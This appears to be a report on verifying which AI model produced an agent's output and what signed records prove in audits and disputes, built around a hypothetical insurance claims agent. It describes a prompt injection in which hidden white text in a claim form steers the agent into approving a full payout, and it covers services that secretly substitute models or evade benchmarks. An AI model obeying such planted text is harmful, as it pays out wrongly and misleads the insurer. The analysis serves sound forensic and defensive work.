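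The agent took 25% to 38% longer to respond inside a TEE than outside one, and the guardrails took 28% to 30% longer. Jin and colleagues attribute this to encryption and to the network proxies that connect the enclave to the outside. The percentages are rough because response times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds around a mean of 2.8 seconds in one test. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to generate and about 5 milliseconds to verify.

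The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. Over a month, that is about $140 instead of $8, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist but hardly to an insurer. Most of the extra cost is for memory, because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the part of the server's memory reserved for the enclave.

#### Why this is not proof of safety

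Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. One reason is that a response with a valid proof has passed a guardrail that makes mistakes. In their test on a set of toxic chat messages, only 59% of the examples the guardrail flagged as unsafe were unsafe, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe ones.

Because anyone can download the guardrail, a dishonest developer can also try different wordings on it in private until a harmful answer gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with false advice and still presents a valid proof.

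The agent is another risk because it isn't measured. If a fault in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The suggested remedy is to accept only text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

#### The models were outside

Every language model in the experiment ran outside the enclave. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers on its provider's machines. The content guardrail used another model, Llama Guard 3, which the wrapper called through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper was programmed to send the text to OpenRouter and apply the verdict that came back, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced that verdict.

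The wrapper can check the certificate of the server it calls, and its public code shows which servers it calls. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those servers. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft on combining attestation with secure connections, explains that a certificate establishes a server's identity but gives no assurance about the software running there, and that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. Like a notarised connection, the wrapper therefore provides good evidence of which server replied but no evidence of which model produced the reply.

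### Binding an outcome to a TPM quote

Many computers contain a simpler security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It doesn't isolate a program from the rest of the machine. It keeps a running record of what the machine has loaded, in registers that software can add to but not set freely:

```
new register value = Hash( old register value ‖ hash of the next component )
```

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they load. On request, the TPM signs its registers together with a short piece of data from the caller. This signed statement is called a quote.

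Sokolov uses that short piece of data to tie an agent's output to the state of the machine. In the experiment, it combined a hash of the outcome with a fresh random number from the verifier. One register stood for the model, so that loading a different model would change the quote. The four cases came out as Sokolov intended:

| What the verifier received | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected registers, fresh random number | Attested |
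| A different value in the model's register | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new random number | Expired |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected |

"Contested" is the most useful verdict for an auditor. It can mean that the agent's signed record shows a properly authorised action, but the hardware quote shows that the machine had loaded something other than the approved model.

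Sokolov acknowledges that almost everything in the experiment was a stand-in. The TPM was a software emulator on one workstation, and the action record was synthetic. The value in the model's register was a label, not the hash of a real model file. A minimal program performed the verifier's checks without examining any chip maker's certificates. The experiment is good evidence that the messages fit together, but it can't show how well real hardware resists an attack.

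The TPM signs whatever outcome hash the software passes to it. A quote for "approve, 2500" shows that a program on a machine in the approved state requested it. To trust that the outcome is real, the verifier also has to know that no program on that machine would request a quote for an invented one.

### Attested inference receipts

Tsyrulnikov's draft defines a receipt for one request to one model running inside a TEE. The receipt contains hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the TEE's attestation document, and a program in the TEE signs it. For full assurance, the verifier must confirm from the attestation document that the signing key belongs to that program. Without this check, someone who stole the key could pair it with a different program's attestation.

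The receipt may refer to an attestation from when the machine started, so the hardware doesn't have to produce a new signature for every answer. Such a receipt shows that the attested program signed it, but not when the inference took place. A nonce from the client would show the client that the receipt is fresh, but it wouldn't show this to a lawyer who reviews the receipt months later and didn't see the client choose the nonce. The draft relies on outside logs to provide independent timestamps and to deal with missing receipts.

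Tsyrulnikov also sorts the receipt's 18 fields by how a verifier can check them. Twelve are self-asserted, including the model's name and version, the time and the sequence number, so the signature shows only that the program wrote these values. A verifier can check four others, including the hashes of the model, request and response, by comparing them with data from other sources. The last two, the attestation document's hash and the measurements, are useful only after the verifier validates that document.

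The model hash comes closest to identifying the model, but it has limits:

- It identifies the stored files. Before running a model, the software may reduce the precision of its numbers or merge steps to save time, and the model that runs can then behave slightly differently from the one in the files.
- By itself, the hash doesn't prove that the program loaded those files. The verifier has to establish this from the attested program's code.
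- The attestation covers only the main processor. Large models do most of their work on graphics processors (GPUs), and the draft forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in a protected mode.

This is an individual Internet-Draft, like Farley's and Chueayen's formats. It is dated 5 July 2026, expires on 6 January 2027, and supports only AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX.

### TRACE

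TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) has larger backers. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over the specification's governance. It says AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi developed TRACE together. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, contributed the specification. TII (2026) lists Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators.

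A TRACE record is a single signed object, backed by a hardware attestation, that describes an agent's runtime environment, software, policies, data classification and the tools it used. It builds on existing standards, including SCITT for logs and the attestation formats that Tsyrulnikov also uses. The insurer could use such a record to show an auditor that its claims agent ran under a certain policy and called the payment tool.

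The project reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its software in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use because automated systems often download the same package many times. The project's page, *TRACE v0.1*, calls the release a developer preview that may change incompatibly before version 1.0. The project's organisation is also unsettled. The announcement at first named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine, the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE have since removed all mention of the coalition.

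Two of the backers make the chips that would sign the evidence. Their involvement makes adoption more likely, but a verifier who distrusts Intel gains nothing from a record that rests on an Intel attestation.

### Which model answered?

Suppose the insurer tested one model thoroughly, told its regulator about it, and then let a cheaper one decide the customer's claim. The output record may still name the tested model. Chueayen's receipts have a field for the model, but the draft lists "that the claimed model ran" among the things the format doesn't establish. Guan likewise says that AEX doesn't aim to prove a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

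#### An audit of unofficial interfaces

The substitution may also happen without the insurer's knowledge. Guan cites an audit of shadow services by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found the 17 services by searching the code behind research papers for addresses that replaced an official provider's address but kept its model names. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the services.

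Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular services between September and December 2025. They asked each for eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 combinations, or endpoints, and used two tests of identity:

- **LLMmap** sends selected questions and measures how far the answers lie from those of known models. The nearest known model is its guess.
- **Model Equality Testing** compares a sample of answers with a sample from the official service and calculates whether both could plausibly come from the same distribution.

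LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised, and three more to the right model but at a suspiciously large distance. The second test rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons.

To measure the tests' error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. For the equality test, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. If the 3% rate held for the real services, we would expect fewer than one false positive among 24 endpoints, so chance can't explain eleven failures.

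An endpoint that failed didn't necessarily give customers a worse model. Only four of the eleven matched a model from a different maker. Others matched a close relative of the advertised model, and some of those relatives were newer or larger. For example, a request for Gemini 2.0 Flash got answers resembling Gemini 2.5 Flash.

LLMmap's guess about the substitute can also be wrong. It matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored just 3.33% on the same competition when Zhang and colleagues tested it, so their suggestion that a substitute can keep pace on standard tests is hard to believe here. Both endpoints were also much farther from LLMmap's reference for GLM-4-9B than the official service was from its reference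 for GPT-5. It seems more likely that the services mixed several models, or that LLMmap picked the nearest entry in its library when the real model was missing. The evidence that these endpoints differed from GPT-5 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they ran GLM-4-9B.

The right model can also give bad answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap test at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at Google to about 37% at the services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. An insurer that checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

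#### What statistical tests can and cannot show

Newer tests need fewer or simpler questions. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Different models strongly favor different answers, so the distribution of answers can identify the model. Across 165 models, the full test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it wrongly rejected genuine models 7.3% of the time and accepted impostors equally often. A shorter version with about a hundred questions had an equal error rate below 11%.

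The reliability of a failed test depends on how common substitution is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 services substitute a model. A test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 93 of them, but also about 66 of the 900 honest services, so roughly four in ten flags would be false. A pass would be more reliable, since only about 7 of the 841 services that passed would be substituting a model. An auditor should follow up a failure with a different test before accusing anyone.

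Such tests can be cheap to run. *KBF* (2026), which compares several of them, reports that it cost $29.78 to collect all the answers one test needed for 12 models.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways a dishonest service can make itself harder to catch, including substituting a model only on randomly chosen requests and evading benchmarks, for example by sending recognisable test questions to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats partial substitution as a separate problem and estimates the share of requests that go to another model. Partial substitution is easy to miss with few questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 LLMmap probes, but if a service substitutes one request in ten at random, there is an 8% chance (0.9<sup>24</sup>) that none reaches the other model.

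The main difficulty for the customer's lawyer is that all these tests measure a service over a period, while the dispute concerns one answer on 3 March. A service that passes in June may have used another model in March, and even one that passed on 3 March may have handled this request differently. Zhang and colleagues write that passing both of their tests indicates "absence of evidence of substitution rather than proof of authenticity".

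#### Running the model again

Through re-computation, a verifier with the model's files could check a single answer by running the recorded request again and seeing whether it produces "approve, 4800.00".

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the verifier needs the sampling settings and the random number generator's exact starting state. Sokolov points out that these are enough only if the numerical software and hardware also behave the same way, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions affects the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a difference that small can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too. Tsyrulnikov also says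 that production inference on such hardware generally can't be reproduced bit for bit.

If a re-run gives a different output, that is therefore weak evidence of substitution unless the original system was set up for exact repetition. A matching output is stronger evidence of which model ran when the answer is more unusual. Many models might write "approve, 4800.00" for this claim, so a match on that answer does little to identify the model. Another model is much less likely to have produced a page of reasoning that matches word for word.

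#### The methods compared

| Method | What a good result shows about the model | Covers this one answer? | Whom the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's signature | The insurer named this model | Yes | Insurer |
| Provider's signature | The provider named this model | Yes | Provider |
| Statistical test | The service behaved like this model during the test | No | Whoever ran the test and supplied the reference answers |
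| Re-computation | This model can produce the same answer under the recorded settings | Yes | Whoever recorded the request and settings |
| Enclave, model outside | The program called this service | Yes | TEE, code reviewers and provider |
| Enclave, model inside | The attested program ran these model files | Yes, if the program ties each answer to the attestation | TEE and code reviewers |

One method can also detect what another misses. Running the model inside an enclave gives the most direct evidence of which model ran, but it wouldn't reveal that the insurer had cut the model's reasoning short unless the attested settings included that limit. A performance test might, since one revealed the fault in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

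The insurer that uses a closed model has fewer options, because only the provider could run the model in an enclave or repeat the computation, and the large providers don't sign their responses. The insurer can buy directly from the provider to avoid shadow services, test the service regularly, and keep the results with its records. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating short tests daily or every few thousand requests, which would at least give the lawyer test results from around 3 March. They also ask providers to offer a simple way to verify which model is answering.

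They add that the provenance of openly released models is not in question if researchers host the models themselves or use a service that runs them in a TEE. A researcher who self-hosts knows which model ran, but the insurer's customer would not, because the insurer would be the host. To convince her lawyer, the insurer would have to run the open model in a TEE that also covers the GPUs, and record the hash of the model's files so that the lawyer could compare it with the hash of the published version.

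## What a valid proof is worth in an audit or a dispute

An authentic record can contain a decision that is wrong, that an attacker steered, or that the agent had no right to make. Suppose the customer's lawyer is satisfied that the agent produced "approve, 4800.00" on 3 March, that the recorder signed it before any middleware ran, that no other run is missing, and that the model was the one the insurer had tested. The insurer may still not owe the customer 4800.

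### Three bad decisions with good records

Suppose the garage's invoice says 1800.00 and the agent misreads it as 4800.00. The output record still verifies, because the recorder signed what the agent wrote. To find the error, the lawyer needs the invoice as the agent received it and a second copy from the garage. The request hash can confirm the agent's copy, or a tool receipt can if the agent fetched the file with a tool. If both copies say 1800.00, the agent made the mistake, and the customer who complained about a cut to 2500 has received 700 too much. If the agent's copy says 4800.00 and the garage's says 1800.00, the agent read its copy correctly, and somebody altered the invoice or a scanner garbled it on the way.

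Now suppose the claim form contained a sentence in white text on a white background that told the agent to approve the full sum. The output record verifies again. So does the request hash, since it covers the form with the sentence in it. The lawyer should look at the text the agent received, because nobody would notice the sentence on a screen. Finding it doesn't establish that it changed the decision. An expert can test that by running the agent many times on the file, with and without the sentence. Say the agent approves the full sum in 95 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 15 of 100 without it:

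```
approvals with the sentence                  95
approvals that would have happened anyway    15
share due to the sentence                    (95 − 15) ÷ 95 ≈ 84%
```

This assumes that the sentence never caused the agent to withhold an approval it would otherwise have given, and that the same model is still available. Even then, 84% is only a probability and doesn't establish what happened in the run on 3 March.

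The test also doesn't show who wrote the sentence. The garage could have planted it in a form that the customer forwarded without suspicion, so the lawyer would want the upload records, the file's editing history and other claims from the same garage. The request hash helps the customer because, if the insurer had added the sentence in June to blame her, the form would no longer match the hash that an outside authority timestamped in March.

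Finally, suppose the invoice really is for 4800.00 and the form is clean, but the insurer lets the agent approve claims only up to 1000 and requires a human adjuster for anything larger. The record is authentic, but the agent had no authority to approve the claim. The evidence that settles this is the rule as it stood on 3 March, the permissions of the agent's account, and any signed statement by a reviewer.

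In many legal systems, a company can be bound by a decision that exceeds its internal limits if it allowed its representative to appear entitled to make that decision. If the insurer's system had emailed the approval to the customer, she could argue that she was entitled to rely on it. But she never saw the approval before the cap was applied, so her stronger argument is probably the policy. The insurer owes her 4800 if the policy covers this damage in full, whatever the agent wrote, but if the policy has a limit of 2500, the record of a larger figure does little to help her claim.

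### A camera that signed pictures it had not taken

Photographers and software developers have already seen valid provenance attached to bad content. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6 III camera that attached signed C2PA credentials to photographs. Nikon said the function helps confirm that images are authentic.

A week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) published a report from photographer Adam Horshack, who had found a way around it. The camera can combine a new exposure with an earlier raw image (unprocessed sensor data) from its memory card. It accepted any valid Z6 III raw file, including one from another camera, and attached its own credentials to the result. Horshack first photographed a screenshot with a second Z6 III that had no C2PA function, then had the first camera sign that photo. He later explained in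 Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* that he had written a program to encode any digital picture in Nikon's raw format. With it, he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

The camera was supposed to sign what its own sensor had observed, but its multiple-exposure mode let Horshack submit a file instead, without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. A recorder in an agent's data path could have a similar bypass, such as a test function that accepts text from a file, and an auditor should ask whether it does.

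According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, which also made the credentials on honest photographs useless as proof. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's service. The forged pictures also still passed in the available checking tools, which didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced that check, his pictures failed.

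An insurer could face the same problem. If someone found such a flaw in its recorder in June, every record made since the recorder was installed would be suspect, including the genuine one from 3 March.

### Malicious software with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. GitLab describes them as malware that steals login credentials. Each version carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source repository and automated process used to build the package.

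SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, explains how the attackers managed this:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran their code with the real project's privileges before anyone had accepted it.
2. That code placed altered files in a cache, which the official release workflow later loaded.
3. During the release, the altered files read a token from the machine's memory. The token identified the workflow to the signing service, so the attackers could use it to publish packages with genuine attestations.

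The attestations correctly named the builder, the repository and the workflow, so a user who checked that a package came from the expected builder would have accepted it.

Several press reports said that the packages had attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this and rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which authenticates the statement but doesn't isolate builds from one another. The project has an interest in defending its levels, but its argument is easy to follow. The attack needed a shared cache that one build could poison for another and a signing credential that the build could reach, and Level 3 forbids both. The project also concedes that Level 3 gives no assurance that the source code was written with good intentions.

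The signs that something was wrong were outside the attestations. Both workflow runs that published the malware failed because a test step had caught a problem. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent rebuild from the same source would also have produced different files. The insurer can make equivalent checks by looking for approvals from agent runs that logged an error, and by having an adjuster assess a sample of claims from the original documents without seeing the agent's answer.

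### What C2PA says about truth

In a paper on common questions, the coalition behind the C2PA standard states that checking its credentials establishes only that the provenance data are well-formed and untampered, that they belong to the file in question, and that the signer is associated with a known trust list (C2PA, 2025). The check doesn't establish whether the data are "true". C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, makes the same point about whether the data are "good" or "bad".

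The specification also gives "authenticity" a narrower meaning than a lawyer would expect. It defines the word as a set of facts that people can verify cryptographically as free from tampering. These facts are assertions, statements that the signer made or gathered when the credential was created. If the insurer signed an assertion that a human had reviewed the claim, a valid credential would show only that the insurer had signed it. To accept that the review took place, the lawyer would also have to trust the insurer, and the specification likewise bases trust on the signer's identity.

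Vendors have begun to apply the standard to agents. Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows* reports that Digimarc, a watermarking company, issues seals for agents' outputs. It issues a seal only if the agent's identity, the output's integrity and the timing of the request meet set criteria. Digimarc says in its announcement that this will help organisations determine whether they can trust an output before anyone acts on it, but the agent that misread 1800.00 as 4800.00 would meet all three criteria.

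### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on logs apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so the rules would cover a health insurer that used an agent to set premiums. Annex III doesn't list the settlement of damage claims, so the rules may not apply to the insurer in this dispute.

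The Act also uses the word "provider" in its own way, for whoever develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that builds its own agent is therefore a provider under the Act, and also a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. Four articles matter for records:

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
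| 13 | The instructions for deployers must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret those logs |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must do the same |

The six-month periods come from the Act as adopted in 2024, and other laws can set different ones. For a decision on 3 March, six months end on 3 September, so the logs could lawfully be deleted long before a customer with three years to sue goes to court.

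None of the four articles requires cryptographic signatures. The most detailed list of what to record is in the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, and that list applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

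The duties also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards as one reason for the heavier burden on companies, and those standards could still affect how companies protect their logs. A system already in service on its starting date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

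#### ArkForge's account of the Act

In its March post, ArkForge claims that Article 13 "now requires" documentation that its recording service helps to provide. The article did not apply then and still doesn't. ArkForge also quotes two passages as the article's text, but neither appears in it. It attributes one of them, on technical documentation and on means of ensuring that a system operates as documented, to Article 13(3)(a). The EU AI Act's *Article 13* requires the provider's identity and contact details at that point. Article 11 covers technical documentation.

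ArkForge also says that Articles 9 and 13 require independent verification, but Article 13 doesn't, and Article 9 deals with the provider's own risk management. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on the market, but it examines the system and doesn't certify each output.

ArkForge also misstates the fines, giving them as 6% of annual global revenue, up to 30 million euros. Those figures appear to come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which set the maximum at whichever of the two was higher. Under the Act as adopted, breaches of the duties on high-risk systems carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The figures of 35 million euros and 7% apply to prohibited practices. An insurer with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 60 million euros for a logging failure, twice ArkForge's maximum.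 For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, and the 2026 amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms.

A signed and independently timestamped record could still help a company show that its logs are intact. That is a good reason to buy such a service, but the Act doesn't require it.

### Evidence and record-keeping rules in the United States

Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) has let a party in US federal court authenticate a record from an electronic process with a qualified person's written certification, instead of calling that person as a witness. The certification must state that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data that the person has verified by a process of digital identification, which usually means comparing hashes. Neither rule requires a digital signature.

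The insurer's engineer could certify that the recorder hashes and signs texts correctly. That certificate wouldn't cover the accuracy of the claims agent's results, which would be much harder to certify. The other side could also still object to authenticated evidence on other grounds, for instance that it is irrelevant or unreliable.

Under a proposed Rule 707, courts would apply the reliability test for experts to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The court would check whether the evidence rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and whether those methods were properly applied. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. If adopted, the rule could not take effect before December 2027 on the usual timetable.

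Whether the rule would matter in the claims dispute depends on what the customer uses the record to prove. If she offers "approve, 4800.00" as evidence that her damage was worth 4800.00, she is using the agent as an expert, and the court would have to ask how reliable it is. If she offers it only to show that somebody cut the amount after the agent answered, the agent's skill at valuing damage hardly matters. The signed record is far better evidence of the cut than of what the damage was worth.

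Record-keeping rules for particular industries are stricter about changes. The Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to companies that make drugs and medical devices. It requires time-stamped audit trails of operators' actions that create, change or delete records, and it forbids changes that obscure earlier information. When a company doesn't control access to the system, the rule lists digital signature standards among the additional measures the company may need. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to requiring cryptographic signing.

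The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 lets securities brokers either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a complete time-stamped audit trail from which they can recreate the original after a change. A broker that keeps only the hash of a record cannot satisfy the second option. Neither option requires a signature.

### Keeping the original and protecting personal data

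The original that would settle a dispute often contains personal data. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. However, people's right to have their data erased doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data to establish or defend legal claims. An insurer can rely on this exception to keep the original for a claim that a customer may realistically contest, but it would have trouble justifying the permanent storage of every unredacted output in case one proved useful.

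#### Is a hash of personal data personal data?

For the insurer, the output record is usually personal data, because it is stored with a claim number and the insurer knows whose claim that is. Hashing a name doesn't make the data anonymous if someone can reasonably trace it back to a person.

If an outside log receives only the record, whether the hash is personal data there depends on what the log's operator could find out. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them, and that it matters whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the person. An unsalted hash can provide those means, because the operator can test guesses at the output. If the hash uses a secret salt, the insurer would have a good argument that it is not personal data in the operator's hands. That argument fails if the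 record also shows the claim number and the operator can link it to a person.

A log that nobody can edit is a bad place for claim numbers, but a customer's lawyer needs to find every entry for the customer's claim. The insurer could create a random label for each claim when it opens, use it in the log instead of the number, and give it to the customer at once. The customer could then search for her entries, while other readers would see only a meaningless string.

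#### What to keep, and for how long

| What the insurer keeps | What it can still show later | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The full original, with restricted access, until the customer can no longer sue | The exact output | It holds the personal data for the whole period |
| The original, encrypted with a separate random key that it destroys on a set date | The exact output until that date | Every copy of the key has to go |
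| Separately salted fields, with the name and its salt deleted early | The amount and the reasons | It has to choose the fields in advance |
| A salted hash and the salt | Whether a text that somebody else presents is the original | It can't produce the text itself |

The encryption key in the second row has to be random. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives the key for each event from one master key, so a deleted event key can be derived again as long as the master key exists. Whichever method the insurer chooses, it should suspend deletion for a claim as soon as the customer complains, or it will look as if it destroyed the evidence.

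Deleted fields should leave a trace. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification requires an editor who removes an assertion to record the removal. The reference to the removed assertion includes a label for the type of information, so a reader can judge whether the removal was acceptable. Farley's salted tree has no such label, so an insurer that used it would need to publish its fixed list of fields. C2PA also forbids editors from removing the assertion that lists the actions performed on a file. An equivalent rule for the insurer would let its privacy filter delete the customer's name but never the receipt for the cap.

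The customer also has a right under the GDPR to a copy of her personal data, which would normally include what the agent wrote about her claim. If the insurer keeps the original, she can probably obtain "approve, 4800.00" without going to court. The insurer could also send her the original and its salt with the decision. She would then hold the evidence herself, and the insurer could delete its copy sooner.

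### Wording for a report or a certificate

An insurer that runs its own recorder, with an outside timestamp, could make this statement about the disputed claim:

> On 3 March 2026, our recorder signed a record of the text "approve, 4800.00", which our software submitted as the claims agent's answer on claim C-1042. An outside timestamp authority confirmed the same day that the record existed. The text in our archive matches the record. We operate both the recorder and the software that supplied the text. The record does not show whether the amount was correct or whether the agent was authorised to approve it.

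The record doesn't support this one:

> This cryptographic certificate proves that our AI assessed claim C-1042 correctly, that the decision was authorised and that nobody altered it.

The insurer would need the garage's invoice to support "correctly" and the approval rules from March to support "authorised". The claim that nobody altered the decision is false, because the insurer's own cap cut it to 2500. Guan recommends similar restraint for AEX. If the issuer is malicious, or the verifier was wrong to trust it, a valid signature proves only that this issuer signed.

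Overstatement can also lead to fines. For high-risk systems, the AI Act allows fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If another company runs the recorder, the insurer should name that company in the fourth sentence of the statement and say whether the company observed the agent's output or received a submission.
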